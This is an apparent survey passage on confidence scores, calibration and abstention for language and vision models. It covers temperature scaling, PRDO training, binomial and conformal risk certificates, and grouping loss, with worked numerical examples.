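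The product of the token probabilities also falls as the answer gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a three-token answer scores 0.86 and a twenty-token answer 0.36. Taking the geometric mean instead removes this effect but can hide uncertainty about an important word. A sentence with nineteen tokens at 0.99 and a colour word at 0.5 has a geometric mean of 0.96.

Mushtaq, Fabian and colleagues (2025) argue in *HARMONY* that scores built from token probabilities often miss how the generated tokens depend on one another, and that learned language patterns can bias these scores. For example, a model may give "yellow" a high probability for any question about a banana, even if the banana in the photograph is green.

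Their method, HARMONY, is a probe, or learned correctness head, that reads a model's internal states. Earlier probes passed these states through a simple network. HARMONY combines three inputs at each token: the token itself, the model's output probability, and the hidden representation, which carries information on how well the text matches the image. Mushtaq and colleagues argue that how a probe processes these signals strongly affects its performance. Selector applied a similar idea to answers from a fixed list.

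Two other scores need no access to the model's internals. An operator can sample several answers to the same question and use the share that agree in meaning, or prompt the model for its confidence as a percentage.

### Two temperatures with different jobs

The sampling temperature of a language model uses the same formula as temperature scaling. It divides the logits of the next token before the model draws one, so it changes the text the model writes, whereas temperature scaling changes the confidence attached to an existing answer.

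The sampling temperature affects agreement between samples. Suppose a model gives three one-word answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At a sampling temperature of 1, about 60% of samples give the first answer. At 0.5, about 78% do, although the model itself has not changed. Close to zero, nearly all samples agree on every question and the agreement score becomes useless. The operator therefore has to fix the sampling temperature before calibrating the score.

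Temperature scaling can then work on any confidence s between 0 and 1 by dividing its log-odds by T:

s′ = 1 / (1 + exp(−ln(s/(1 − s)) / T))

Dividing the log-odds by T = 2 lowers a stated confidence of 80% to 67%. Scores of exactly 0 or 1 have infinite log-odds, so they need clipping first. The operator fits T on held-out answers marked right or wrong.

| Score | What T divides | Can T change the ranking? |
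|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The logits of every token, or the log-odds of the finished score | Yes, if it acts on each token |
| Agreement between samples | The log-odds of the share that agree | No |
| Stated percentage | The log-odds of the percentage | No |
| Probe on internal states | The probe's output logit | No |

The three entries are "No" for the same reason as for a two-class network. Each score is a single probability that the answer is right, so dividing its log-odds by any positive T keeps the answers in the same order. Scaling also can't separate ties, which arise because ten samples allow at most ten levels of agreement and stated percentages tend to be round numbers.

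Applying temperature scaling to each token can change how answers rank by probability, because an answer can contain several tokens. Suppose each token is a choice between two options. One answer has a single token with probability 0.80, and another has two tokens with probability 0.90 each, for a product of 0.81. Applying T = 2 to every token lowers the first answer to 0.67 and the second to 0.56, which reverses their order. Scaling the probability of each whole answer instead would preserve the order.

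### Asking the model for a percentage

Stated confidence is useful because an operator needs to see only the model's text to use it. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) examines it in vision-language models. Its prompts call for step-by-step reasoning if that helps, followed by an answer and a confidence score in separate fields. One version covers ten-option questions about videos. The prompts include a sample reply with a confidence of 80%, which could bias the models towards that number.

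Wieczorek and colleagues cite this study to support their view that asking vision-language models to state their confidence has mostly not worked. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) suggests a possible cause, that the stated number may have little to do with the reasoning the model has just written.

*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* asks a model for two confidence scores from 0 to 10, one for what it saw and one for how it reasoned. It then varies parts of the written reasoning and measures how much the model's distribution over scores changes, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the divergence for the vision score was at most 0.1 in about 64–73% of cases. The share was higher, about 70–79%, for VL-Calibration-8B, a model trained for better calibration. The paper concludes that calibration training does not remove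 the disconnect between the written reasoning and the scores.

A score that reflects how hard the question is should stay much the same however the model words its reasoning, so a stable score isn't necessarily a bad one. But such a score can't reveal a mistake in one particular chain of reasoning, which an operator would want the model to detect.

### Training the distribution that follows the reasoning

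A reasoning model can provide a proper probability distribution over the options when the question lists them. In *OpenJev-RLCD*, Gao and Wang (2026) let the model write its reasoning, called a rationale, up to a marker that announces the answer. They then read the probabilities of the option letters instead of sampling a letter, and use the largest probability as the confidence score.

Rationales tend to end decisively. If the text concludes that the answer is C, the next token is almost certainly C, whether or not the reasoning was sound. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes this worse because it rewards only correct answers. If an option is right 70% of the time, the expected reward is highest when the model always picks it, so training pushes that option's probability towards 1.

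In a later version of the paper, titled *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, Gao and Wang call their alternative post-rationale distribution optimization (PRDO). It scores the option probabilities u directly. If y is the right option, the score is

J(u, y) = 2u_y − Σ_k u_k²

This is the Brier score reversed so that higher is better. If the first of two options is right 70% of the time, giving it a probability of 1 scores 0.40 on average, and giving it 0.7 scores 0.58, the maximum. The model therefore does best by reporting the true probability.

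PRDO scores the distribution after each rationale separately, because averaging over rationales first would reward disagreement. Suppose one rationale leads to a probability of 1 and another to 0.4. Their average is the ideal 0.7 and gets the full score of 0.58, but each rationale alone scores only 0.40. A system that runs the model once per question would get one of the bad distributions. In the experiments, scoring each rationale separately gave a better Brier score for single queries in three of four combinations of model and task. It also improved the average of four rationales in all four combinations.

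Each training step samples rationales from the current model but adjusts only the option probabilities that follow them. A penalty called the token anchor keeps the model's text close to what it wrote before training. An early version also trained the rationales, without any such penalty, and the model stopped writing them within about 100 steps because learning to hedge was easier without them.

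### What temperature scaling fixed and what it left

The evaluation used four models with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters and two tasks. The first, MMLU-Pro, consists of knowledge questions with ten options each, and 1,000 questions were used for testing. The second, GSM8K-Verify, is to decide whether a proposed answer to a mathematics word problem is correct. Gao and Wang fitted a temperature for every method on 300 separate questions.

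These are the results for the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, on MMLU-Pro. GRPO is a common form of reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. RLCR also rewards the model for stating an accurate confidence after its answer. The NAURC values follow from the published AURC, E-AURC and accuracy.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | ECE, unscaled | ECE, scaled | AURC, scaled | NAURC, scaled | Coverage at 20% risk (%) |
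|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0 | 0.448 | 0.063 | 0.660 | 0.83 | 0.1 |
| Direct answers, no reasoning | 34.2 | 0.176 | 0.025 | 0.473 | 0.50 | 9.7 |
| GRPO | 31.9 | 0.614 | 0.044 | 0.605 | 0.79 | 0.4 |
| RLCR, stated confidence | 29.9 | 0.054 | 0.064 | 0.635 | 0.82 | 0.9 |
| PRDO | 35.5 | 0.120 | 0.030 | 0.444 | 0.45 | 12.7 |

Temperature scaling cut the GRPO model's calibration error from 0.614 to 0.044, close to PRDO's. But its confidence scores still ranked right answers above wrong ones not much better than chance, so it could answer almost no questions at 20% risk. Before scaling, the MMLU-Pro models trained with GRPO gave at least 0.99 confidence to between 61% and 69% of their wrong answers, compared with about 1% or less for those trained with PRDO.

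Gao and Wang report AURC only after temperature scaling. On GSM8K-Verify the unscaled AURC would be the same, because temperature cannot change how questions with only two options rank by confidence. It can change the ranking of ten-option questions, such as those in MMLU-Pro. Gao and Wang say that the ranking there stayed largely the same, but the size of the effect on AURC is unknown without the unscaled value.

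RLCR had the lowest calibration error before scaling but one of the worst rankings. During training, its stated confidence settled near the model's average accuracy, so it gave roughly the same number for every question. On GSM8K-Verify, Qwen3-0.6B trained this way had an AURC of 0.182, which is what a random ranking would give at its error rate of 18.0%. Temperature scaling couldn't improve the ranking, even with ten options, because the evaluation gives the stated confidence to the chosen option and splits the rest evenly among the others. One number therefore determines the whole distribution, and changing the temperature preserves the order. Gao and Wang designed the RLCR comparison after seeing test results, so it is weaker evidence than their planned comparison with GRPO.

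The model trained to answer directly is a stronger baseline than GRPO. It doesn't reason, yet its NAURC of 0.50 is close to PRDO's 0.45, and its coverage was not significantly lower than PRDO's on Qwen3-0.6B. On the three larger models, PRDO could answer 8 to 12 percentage points more of the questions at 20% risk than direct answering. Much of PRDO's large lead over GRPO therefore comes from how badly GRPO ranks its answers.

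A control experiment supports using J as the score. Replacing it with 2u_y − 1, which rewards only correctness, gave clearly worse AURCs in three of four cases but did not significantly change accuracy.

### Coverage at a controlled error rate

The coverages in the table come from thresholds chosen with the test labels. Gao and Wang also chose thresholds on separate data, using a statistical bound meant to keep the error rate within 20% with a probability of at least 0.9. These are the coverages on the MMLU-Pro test questions in percent, averaged over three training runs, where a run with no acceptable threshold counts as zero:

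| Model | Direct answers | GRPO | PRDO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0 | 0 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8.3 | 0 | 14.0 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 11.6 | 0 | 20.2 |
| Phi-4-mini | 22.6 | 0 | 36.3 |

The actual error rates with PRDO were between 6.8% and 18.4%, always within the limit. But the guarantee reduces coverage. With the best threshold in hindsight, Qwen3-1.7B could have answered 27.8% of the questions instead of 14.0%. At a limit of 10%, Phi-4-mini was the only model with an acceptable threshold on this task.

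Letting Qwen3-1.7B write up to 2,048 tokens before answering increased PRDO's lead over GRPO in coverage on MMLU-Pro, but reduced its lead in accuracy and AURC. Accuracy rose by 11 points with PRDO and 13 with GRPO. With the best threshold chosen in hindsight, coverage at 20% risk rose from 27.8% to 46.7% with PRDO, but only from 0.5% to 0.7% with GRPO, whose confidence still couldn't be used to identify its correct answers.

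### Where the gains did not hold

PRDO did less well at checking mathematics. On Qwen3-0.6B, it reduced AURC by 0.093 compared with GRPO but lowered accuracy by 2.7 points. With five training runs instead of three, the accuracy loss was 2.0 points. On Qwen3-1.7B, the two methods did not differ significantly in accuracy, Brier score or AURC.

That last result conflicts with the paper's first version, which reported that Qwen3-1.7B could decide 81% of the GSM8K-Verify items with at most 5% errors, compared with 19% for GRPO. The first version had no effective anchor on the text during the first training stage and used a second stage that also rewarded good rationales.

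The anchor seems to explain part of the change. Without it, the earlier recipe lowered Phi-4-mini's accuracy on this task from 95.2% before any training to 77.5%. With the anchor, accuracy was 96.0%. But the anchor also seems to have kept Qwen3-1.7B overconfident. With it, 92% of that model's wrong answers had an unscaled confidence of at least 0.99, compared with 31% without it. The 81% figure comes from the recipe that lowered Phi-4-mini's accuracy, and an operator shouldn't expect it from PRDO in general.

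All of these tasks use text and have a short list of options. The results don't show whether the method would work for a model that processes images, generates free-form answers or has many times more parameters.

### Checking again before abstaining

A strict error limit makes a system withhold many correct answers. At 1% risk on VQAv2, for example, BEiT-3 large with ordinary training lost about 60% of the credit it would have received by answering every question.

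A system can gather more evidence about a doubtful answer before abstaining. Srinivasan and colleagues (2024) use external vision tools and an additional language model to assess uncertainty, without changing the original model. Wieczorek and colleagues object that this adds computation and new places for the uncertainty estimate to fail, but doesn't make the original model more reliable.

Such a check has to be very accurate to be useful at low risk. Suppose a system has refused 1,000 answers, of which 700 are right, and the check recovers 350 of the right ones. To keep the error rate among the recovered answers within 1%, it can let through at most 3 of the 300 wrong ones. A check that makes the same mistakes as the original model, for instance because both misread a blurred sign, would quickly exceed that limit.

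## Setting the threshold and certifying an error rate

A confidence score ranks answers, but an operator still has to choose the threshold below which the system abstains. The operator can base the threshold on how much harm an error does, which works only if the scores are calibrated probabilities, or set a limit on the error rate and find a threshold that meets it on held-out data.

### A threshold from costs

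Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer costs c and an abstention earns nothing, as in effective reliability. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns p − c · (1 − p) on average. This is positive when

p > c / (1 + c)

| Cost of an error, c | Answer when p exceeds | Chance of error tolerated per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.909 | 9.1% |
| 50 | 0.980 | 2.0% |
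| 100 | 0.990 | 0.99% |

This is Chow's rule in modern notation. The rule rejects an input when the chance of error exceeds the loss from rejecting divided by the loss from an error, with both losses measured relative to a right answer. Here an abstention loses 1 and an error loses 1 + c, so the rule rejects when the chance of error exceeds 1/(1 + c). *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) credits Chow with deriving the best possible trade-off between errors and rejections when the likelihoods are known.

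A neural network only estimates these probabilities, so calibration matters here even if it doesn't change how the inputs are ranked. With c = 10, the rule would make the squeezed two-class model from the first section refuse every input, because its confidence never exceeds 0.55. An operator who calibrates the scores first can use the rule directly and change c later without retuning.

When the penalty for a wrong answer is high, confidence must be more accurate than most calibration makes it. The variational version of BEiT-3 large had a low ECE of 0.018 on VQAv2, but at c = 100 the tolerated chance of error is only 0.0099. If the model were overconfident by 0.018 at the threshold, an answer with a stated confidence of 0.990 would be right 97.2% of the time. Giving that answer would lose 1.8 points on average, compared with the 1 point that a right answer earns.

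Setting a threshold depends on the gap between confidence and accuracy near that threshold. The expected calibration error (ECE) does not show this gap, because it averages over all predictions. An ECE of 0.018 could come from a gap of 9 percentage points on the most confident fifth of the answers and no gap elsewhere. Measuring the gap near the threshold takes a lot of data. With 1,000 held-out predictions with confidence near 0.99, the measured accuracy still has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points.

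Wieczorek and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing the threshold that gives the highest effective reliability on validation data. This works for any score, including μ − σ, which is not a probability. However, the threshold then depends on a few confident errors in the validation set.

A penalty of c = 100 for a wrong answer and an error limit of 1% can lead to different decisions, because the penalty rule applies to each answer separately, while a limit on selective risk applies to the average. Suppose half of a system's possible answers are right 99.9% of the time and the other half 98.1%. Giving all of them produces an error rate of exactly 1%, which meets the limit. Under the penalty rule, the system withholds the second half, because each of those answers would lose 0.92 on average.

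### How well validation thresholds hold up

Costs are often hard to state, and many operators start from a tolerable error rate instead. The simplest method is to take the lowest threshold at which the error rate on held-out data stays within the limit. In an appendix, Wieczorek and colleagues tested this on their visual question answering networks. They chose thresholds on validation data and measured the error rate on the test set.

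They did this for four methods: AdamW, Monte Carlo dropout, variational learning with the mean weights, and variational learning with 64 draws. The following table is based on figures averaged over three training runs.

| Validation error rate | Test error rate, VQAv2 | Above target | Test error rate, NLVR2 | Above target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.37–0.67% | 5 of 12 | 0.33–0.90% | 4 of 8 |
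| 1% | 0.77–1.23% | 8 of 12 | 0.77–1.17% | 4 of 8 |
| 5% | 5.10–5.30% | 12 of 12 | 4.43–4.93% | 0 of 8 |
| 10% | 10.00–10.43% | 11 of 12 | 9.20–9.87% | 0 of 8 |

At loose error limits, the thresholds transferred well, missing the target by less than a tenth of its value in nearly every case. At a limit of 0.5%, the worst miss was 80% of the target, for the mean weights of BEiT-3 base on NLVR2. No method's thresholds transferred clearly better than the others'.

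When test error misses the 5% or 10% target, it is nearly always above the target on VQAv2 and below it on NLVR2. All the methods used the same questions, so the most likely explanation is that the VQAv2 test questions were slightly harder than the validation questions, and the NLVR2 ones slightly easier. Choosing the lowest threshold that meets the target on the validation data also pushes test error up, because it favours thresholds whose validation error was low by chance.

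Chance explains much of the spread at low risk. Variational BEiT-3 large answers about 6,200 of the 21,878 validation questions at 0.5% risk, which allows about 31 errors. If every answer were scored as either right or wrong, the standard error would be about 0.09 percentage points, so the test result of 0.60% is slightly more than one standard error above the target. An operator who needs assurance that the true risk is within the limit has to leave a margin.

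### How many examples an assurance needs

The margin comes from the binomial distribution. Suppose the threshold was fixed beforehand, and the system accepts n held-out examples and gets e of them wrong. The upper bound b on the true error rate solves

Σ_{j=0}^{e} C(n, j) · b^j · (1 − b)^(n−j) = δ

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j of n examples. If the true error rate were b, a sample with e or fewer errors would turn up with probability only δ. Statisticians call this the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of held-out examples, the true error rate is no higher than b.

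If the system makes no errors, the equation reduces to (1 − b)^n = δ. At 95% assurance (δ = 0.05), certifying an error rate of at most 1% requires 299 error-free accepted examples. A bound of 0.5% requires 598, and 0.1% requires 2,995. If the system makes one error, the 1% bound requires 473 accepted examples, and if it makes two, 628.

The 299 examples must all be accepted ones, so a system that answers 10% of inputs needs about 3,000 labelled examples. Even a threshold with a true error rate of 0.5%, well within a 1% limit, has only a 22% chance of producing no errors on 299 accepted examples. A larger sample makes such a threshold more likely to pass because the test can then allow some errors.

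*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) uses Hoeffding's inequality instead of the binomial bound. The chance that the measured selective risk is off by more than ε, in either direction, is then at most 2 · exp(−2nε²). In the one-sided form, certifying a selective risk of 1% takes 14,979 accepted examples without an error. This is about 50 times as many as the binomial bound requires, because Hoeffding's inequality does not account for how little a rate near zero varies from sample to sample. However, it also covers partial credit, as in VQAv2, while the binomial bound requires each answer to be right or wrong.

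### The selection algorithm with guaranteed risk

The binomial bound holds for one threshold fixed in advance, but an operator usually wants the data to help find it. Geifman and El-Yaniv gave an algorithm for this in 2017, called selection with guaranteed risk. It takes a trained classifier, a confidence score, m labelled examples, a target error rate r* and a permitted chance of failure δ:

1. Sort the examples from least to most confident.
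2. Take the example in the middle of the range still under search and use its confidence as a trial threshold.
3. Accept every example at or above that threshold, and count the accepted examples and the errors among them.
4. Compute the binomial bound b, using δ/k instead of δ, where k is log₂ m rounded up.
5. If b is below r*, continue in the lower half of the range, where coverage is higher. Otherwise continue in the upper half.
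6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there have been k trials, then return the last threshold and its bound.

Each trial halves the range, so 5,000 examples need 13 trials. The division by k is a Bonferroni correction. If each of k bounds fails with probability at most δ/k, the chance that any of them fails is at most δ.

As written, the algorithm returns the last threshold it tried, even if that one failed the test in step 5. An operator should keep the lowest threshold that passed. The correction also counts only the k thresholds that the search visits, although the observed errors determine which ones those are. This probably does little harm if the error rate falls steadily as the threshold rises, because raising the threshold by mistake then leads only to safer thresholds.

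Geifman and El-Yaniv set δ to 0.001 and tested the resulting thresholds on separate images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. In all 38 tests, the error rate on the new images stayed below the target.

However, the paper reports tighter bounds than its own equation allows. For a 1% target on CIFAR-10, the system accepted about 3,911 held-out images and misclassified about 31 of them. The paper reports a bound of 0.99%, but for those counts the equation gives about 1.3% for a single threshold and 1.5% with the correction. A bound of 0.99% would carry an assurance of about 88%, not 99.9%. The best-known result, an error rate of 2% on almost 60% of ImageNet images, has the same problem, since the corrected bound is about 2.3%. The thresholds worked in these tests, but with a smaller safety margin than the paper claims.

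### Trying many thresholds honestly

More recent work usually fixes a list of candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration labels, then divides δ by the length of the list. The operator can then compare all the candidates freely. The cost grows only slowly with the number of candidates, as the accepted examples needed for 95% assurance show, again with no errors:

| Error limit | One threshold | 20 thresholds | 315 thresholds |
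|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 597 | 871 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 1,196 | 1,746 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,989 | 8,744 |

The last column matches *ShiftGuard*, which certifies thresholds for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Its 315 rules combine five confidence scores, 21 candidate thresholds for each score and three calibration set sizes. With 1,000 calibration images and a 5% error limit, the system using softmax entropy answered 84.8% of the test images, and 2.05% of those answers were wrong. The error rate was less than half the limit because the bound has to allow for sampling error in the calibration set.

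The study also tried a score that combines the network's confidence with how far the image's internal features lie from the average for its predicted class. This score ranked errors less well. With 1,000 calibration images, it allowed the system to answer 80.6% of images, but with 250 the system could not certify any threshold at the 5% limit. A worse ranking therefore does more harm when labels are scarce. The study tested only one network, trained once on one dataset, and used a deliberately simple distance measure.

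A poor ranking can make certification impossible even with plenty of labels. In *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) fixed 19 thresholds in advance and used 1,000 calibration questions for each certificate on MMLU-Pro. At their 20% error limit with 90% assurance, 24 accepted answers with no errors would have been enough to certify a threshold. PRDO produced a certified threshold in 10 of 12 runs, and GRPO in none.

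An operator can avoid the correction by splitting the labelled data. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), which uses the proof-checking program Lean to decide which answers to accept, includes a version of this that chooses one threshold on development data and certifies only that threshold on calibration data. The first column of the table then applies, but there is no second candidate if the threshold fails. The guarantee covers the whole frozen pipeline, from generating the answers to accepting them, so changing any part of it requires a new certificate.

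All these certificates apply to the average error rate over inputs like those in the calibration set. They do not cover individual answers or particular subgroups, and they no longer hold when the data change.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction offers a different response to uncertainty. The system returns a set of possible labels instead of abstaining, and the set contains the true label with a chosen probability 1 − α. Dabah and Tirer (2024), in *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*, describe the procedure in three steps:

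1. Define a score s(x, y) that is high when label y fits input x badly, such as 1 minus the network's probability for y.
2. Compute the score of the true label for each of n calibration examples, and let q be the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
3. For a new input, return every label whose score is at most q.

With 99 calibration examples and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest score. If q is 0.8, the system returns every class with a probability of at least 0.2. If a new example comes from the same source as the other 99, its true label's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. The score therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than q, in which case the returned set contains the true label. This guarantee holds even if the network is uncalibrated or inaccurate, though a bad network produces larger sets.

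The coverage guarantee is an average over inputs and calibration samples. It does not give the error rate among the answers a system gives on its own. Suppose an operator accepts a prediction only when its set contains exactly one label. Of 100 inputs, 60 get single-label sets, 50 of them correct, and 40 get larger sets that all include the true label. The sets contain the true label for 90 of the 100 inputs, which meets a 90% guarantee, but 10 of the 60 accepted predictions are wrong.

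Sets can also be empty. Dabah and Tirer report an average size of 0.91 for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with the score in step 1, so at least 9% of the images got no label. The network was right on 94.6% of images, more than the 90% required, and the procedure brought coverage down to about 90% by returning empty sets for some of them.

### Temperature and the size of the sets

Dabah and Tirer tested whether it helps to calibrate a network before building prediction sets from its probabilities. They used six networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, three ways of building the sets, and 100 random choices of the calibration data.

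The least ambiguous set-valued classifier (LAC) uses the score in step 1. Adaptive prediction sets (APS) instead add up the probabilities from the most likely label down to y, which aims for more even coverage across inputs. Regularised adaptive prediction sets (RAPS) add a penalty for labels far down the list, to keep the sets small. All six networks were overconfident, so calibration raised their temperature above 1. These are the average set sizes at 90% coverage:

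| Network | Fitted T | LAC before and after | APS before and after | RAPS before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 1.23 | 1.95, 1.92 | 6.34, 11.1 | 2.71, 4.30 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 1.52 | 1.62, 1.57 | 5.31, 9.14 | 2.88, 4.96 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 1.76 | 0.91, 0.91 | 1.04, 1.13 | 0.98, 1.05 |

Temperature scaling hardly affected LAC but greatly enlarged the APS and RAPS sets on the harder datasets. For the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, the sets grew for about a third of the images, stayed the same size for about half, and shrank for only a small minority, so the increase was not due to a few extreme images.

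A higher temperature spreads the probability over more labels, so it takes more labels to reach any given total. The cut-off q also falls, as Dabah and Tirer prove for APS and RAPS, but usually not by enough to compensate. Hard examples largely determine q, and their probabilities are already spread out, so the temperature changes them less than it changes a typical confident prediction. The proof that typical sets should grow covers only small changes around a given set of probabilities, so the main evidence is experimental.

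The larger sets did bring coverage closer to 90% in the 5% of classes with the worst coverage. For APS on the CIFAR-100 ResNet-50, Dabah and Tirer found that calibration reduced this gap from 12.6 to 9.0 percentage points. Overall coverage stayed at 90%, as the theory requires.

They therefore recommend two temperatures, one for the probabilities shown to people and another for the prediction sets. The second is chosen according to whether small sets or uniform coverage matters more. Separate temperatures are especially useful to an operator who abstains whenever a set has several labels, because calibrating first could increase abstentions without improving accuracy.

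### Risk control for abstention

Conformal risk control extends the method from missed labels to other losses. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, gives the standard recipe. Each example has a loss between 0 and 1 that never rises as the setting θ increases. The operator picks the smallest θ for which

(total loss on n calibration examples) / (n + 1) ≤ α − 1/(n + 1)

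and the expected loss on a new example is then at most α.

An operator can directly limit the share of all inputs that become accepted errors, because raising the threshold never adds accepted errors. With 999 calibration examples and a limit of α = 1%, the operator chooses the lowest threshold that accepts at most 9 errors. But if the system answers only 20% of inputs, an error rate of 1% over all inputs is an error rate of 5% among its answers.

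Selective risk is harder to control because it can go up when the threshold rises. If one of ten answers is wrong, removing a correct one raises the error rate from 10% to 11%. Angelopoulos notes that the standard method can fail arbitrarily badly for such losses. He bounds how far the error rate can exceed α on average under the simple rule used in the visual question answering experiments, which takes the lowest threshold that meets the limit on the calibration data.

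The bound depends on K, the largest number of places in the confidence order by which the threshold moves when someone leaves out a single example. The extra term is

β = 2 · max(α, 1 − α) · E[K] / (n + 1)

With α = 5%, 1,000 calibration examples and an average K of 5, β is about 0.95 percentage points. K is small when the error rate crosses the limit once and steeply, and large when the risk-coverage curve stays close to the limit over a wide range. Coverage at risk is also unstable when the curve stays close to the limit in this way.

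Angelopoulos's limit on how far the error rate among answers (the selective risk) can exceed α should be β divided by coverage, not β. The derivation uses β to bound an average over all inputs, including those the system refuses, so it supports the stated limit only when the system answers everything. In the example, the selective risk could exceed α by up to 1.9 percentage points at 50% coverage and 9.5 points at 10%.

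*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) restricts the search to a finite list of settings. The amount by which the risk can exceed its target then grows only with the logarithm of the list's length and shrinks as the calibration set grows. A matching lower bound shows that this rule cannot do better without further assumptions.

Both results control the expected error rate, which is a weaker guarantee than the binomial certificate. A method with an expected error rate of 1% could produce thresholds with a 0.5% error rate from half of all calibration samples and 1.5% from the other half. An operator has only one calibration sample and cannot tell which half it belongs to. With a binomial certificate at 95% confidence, at most one calibration sample in twenty leads to a threshold that exceeds the error limit. Expected-value methods suit an organisation that sets many thresholds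 and cares about the total number of errors, but a binomial certificate is more suitable for a single medical system.

*LEC* (2025) also controls the error rate among accepted answers on average, both for single models and for systems that pass inputs from one model to another. Its guarantee holds trivially if the chosen threshold accepts nothing. Error limits in general have this weakness, because a system can meet any of them by refusing nearly every input.

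Some recent methods therefore put conditions on coverage as well. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) uses one threshold to decide which inputs to accept and a second to set the size of the prediction sets for those inputs. It looks for the smallest sets that meet requirements on both coverage and risk. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* jointly bounds the error rate among answers, the share of inputs answered and the usefulness of the system as a whole. An operator who can quantify the harm from errors and abstentions could use such a certificate to check on held-out data that the system is worth running, without relying on its probabilities being calibrated.

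## Failures that average calibration hides

Suppose a classifier makes 10,000 predictions and gives 2,000 of them a confidence of 99.9%, but only 98% of those 2,000 are correct. If the other 8,000 are perfectly calibrated, the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.2 × 0.019 = 0.0038. That looks excellent, since the best correction in Le-Coz and colleagues' ImageNet comparison reached 0.0052. But at 99.9% confidence, we would expect 2 errors in the 2,000 predictions, and the classifier makes 40.

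A cautious operator would accept these high-confidence predictions first. If a right answer earns 1 unit and a wrong one loses 100, the stated confidence implies an average gain of 0.90 units per answer, but the operator actually loses an average of 1.02 units.

### What the ECE misses and what it adds

The choice of bins can hide the gap completely. Suppose the top bin runs from 0.9 to 1 and also holds 2,000 underconfident predictions, with a confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.969. The bin's average confidence and accuracy are then both 0.9745, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, note that binning biases the measured calibration error downwards.

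Sampling noise biases the measured ECE upwards, because the ECE adds up absolute gaps and chance differences between bins don't cancel. A perfectly calibrated model has a true ECE of zero. If it makes 10,000 predictions, all with a confidence very close to 0.9, its measured ECE will average about 0.008 with 10 bins of equal size and about 0.024 with 100. The confident errors add only 0.0038, which is less than either figure.

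*Improving Predictor Reliability with Selective Recalibration* (Zollo, Deng and colleagues, 2024) uses bins with equal numbers of predictions, citing earlier work that found less bias this way. This helps with the average, but a group of very confident predictions can still be smaller than one bin.

Counting the errors directly is a much more sensitive test. In a test set of only 1,000 predictions, the same classifier would give about 200 of them a confidence of 99.9% and get about 4 of those wrong. If the stated confidence were correct, fewer than one in 10,000 such test sets would contain 4 or more errors. An evaluation should therefore report the number of answers above the operating threshold, the number of errors among them and the number of errors the confidence implies.

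### Wrong labels among the confident errors

Some of the 40 errors may be mistakes in the labels. If annotators mislabelled 1% of the test examples at random, about 20 of the 2,000 confident predictions would count as wrong even though they were right. The real error rate would be about 1%, which is still ten times the stated rate.

Wrong labels do more damage in the data used to fit a correction. With 1% of labels wrong, even a perfect classifier appears to be right only 99% of the time, so a flexible correction will lower its confidence to about 0.99. At an error cost of 100, the cost rule accepts an answer only when confidence exceeds 0.9901, so the system would refuse every input.

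Checking the confident errors by hand takes little time because there are few of them, but it can't find cases where the classifier and the annotator made the same mistake. It also can't help when the image itself is ambiguous. The repeated labels that Rabanser and Papernot recommend are more useful in that case. If seven of ten pathologists see a tumour in an image, a target of 0.7 is more informative than a single "yes".

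### Inputs that share a score but not a risk

Even a calibrated score can be badly wrong about individual inputs. Perez-Lebel and colleagues give the example of patients to whom a classifier assigns a cancer risk of 0.6. Exactly 60% of them have cancer, so the score is calibrated. But the patients fall into two subgroups of equal size, and everyone in one subgroup has cancer, while only 20% of the other do.

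They call the resulting error the grouping loss. Let S be the model's score, C the true rate of positive cases among inputs with that score, and Q the true probability for an individual input. For a two-class problem, the Brier score splits into three parts:

Brier score = E[(S − C)²] + E[(C − Q)²] + E[Q · (1 − Q)]

The first part is the calibration loss, the second is the grouping loss, and the third is randomness that no model can remove. In the cancer example, the Brier score of 0.24 is the sum of a calibration loss of 0, a grouping loss of 0.16 and randomness of 0.08. Two thirds of the error is therefore avoidable in principle, but a calibration curve would not show this.

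An abstention threshold on the score therefore has to accept both subgroups or neither. If the system accepts them and predicts cancer, it is always right in the first subgroup and wrong 80% of the time in the second.

Measuring the grouping loss is difficult because Q is unknown when each input has one label. Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound instead:

1. Collect the inputs with similar scores.
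2. Divide them into regions according to their features.
3. Compute the rate of positive cases in each region.
4. Measure how much these rates vary, with a correction for sampling noise.

If inputs with a score of 0.7 split into two equal-sized regions with rates of 0.6 and 0.8, the grouping loss at that score is at least 0.01, and more if risks also vary within each region.

Binning needs another correction, in the opposite direction to the earlier one. Suppose a perfect model's scores are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, and all fall in one bin. The true probabilities in that bin vary because the scores do, which produces an apparent grouping loss of 0.021. Perez-Lebel and colleagues subtract an estimate of this amount. Using their method, they found grouping loss in pretrained vision and language networks, notably when the test data differed from the training data.

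### Multicalibration and predicting one's own errors

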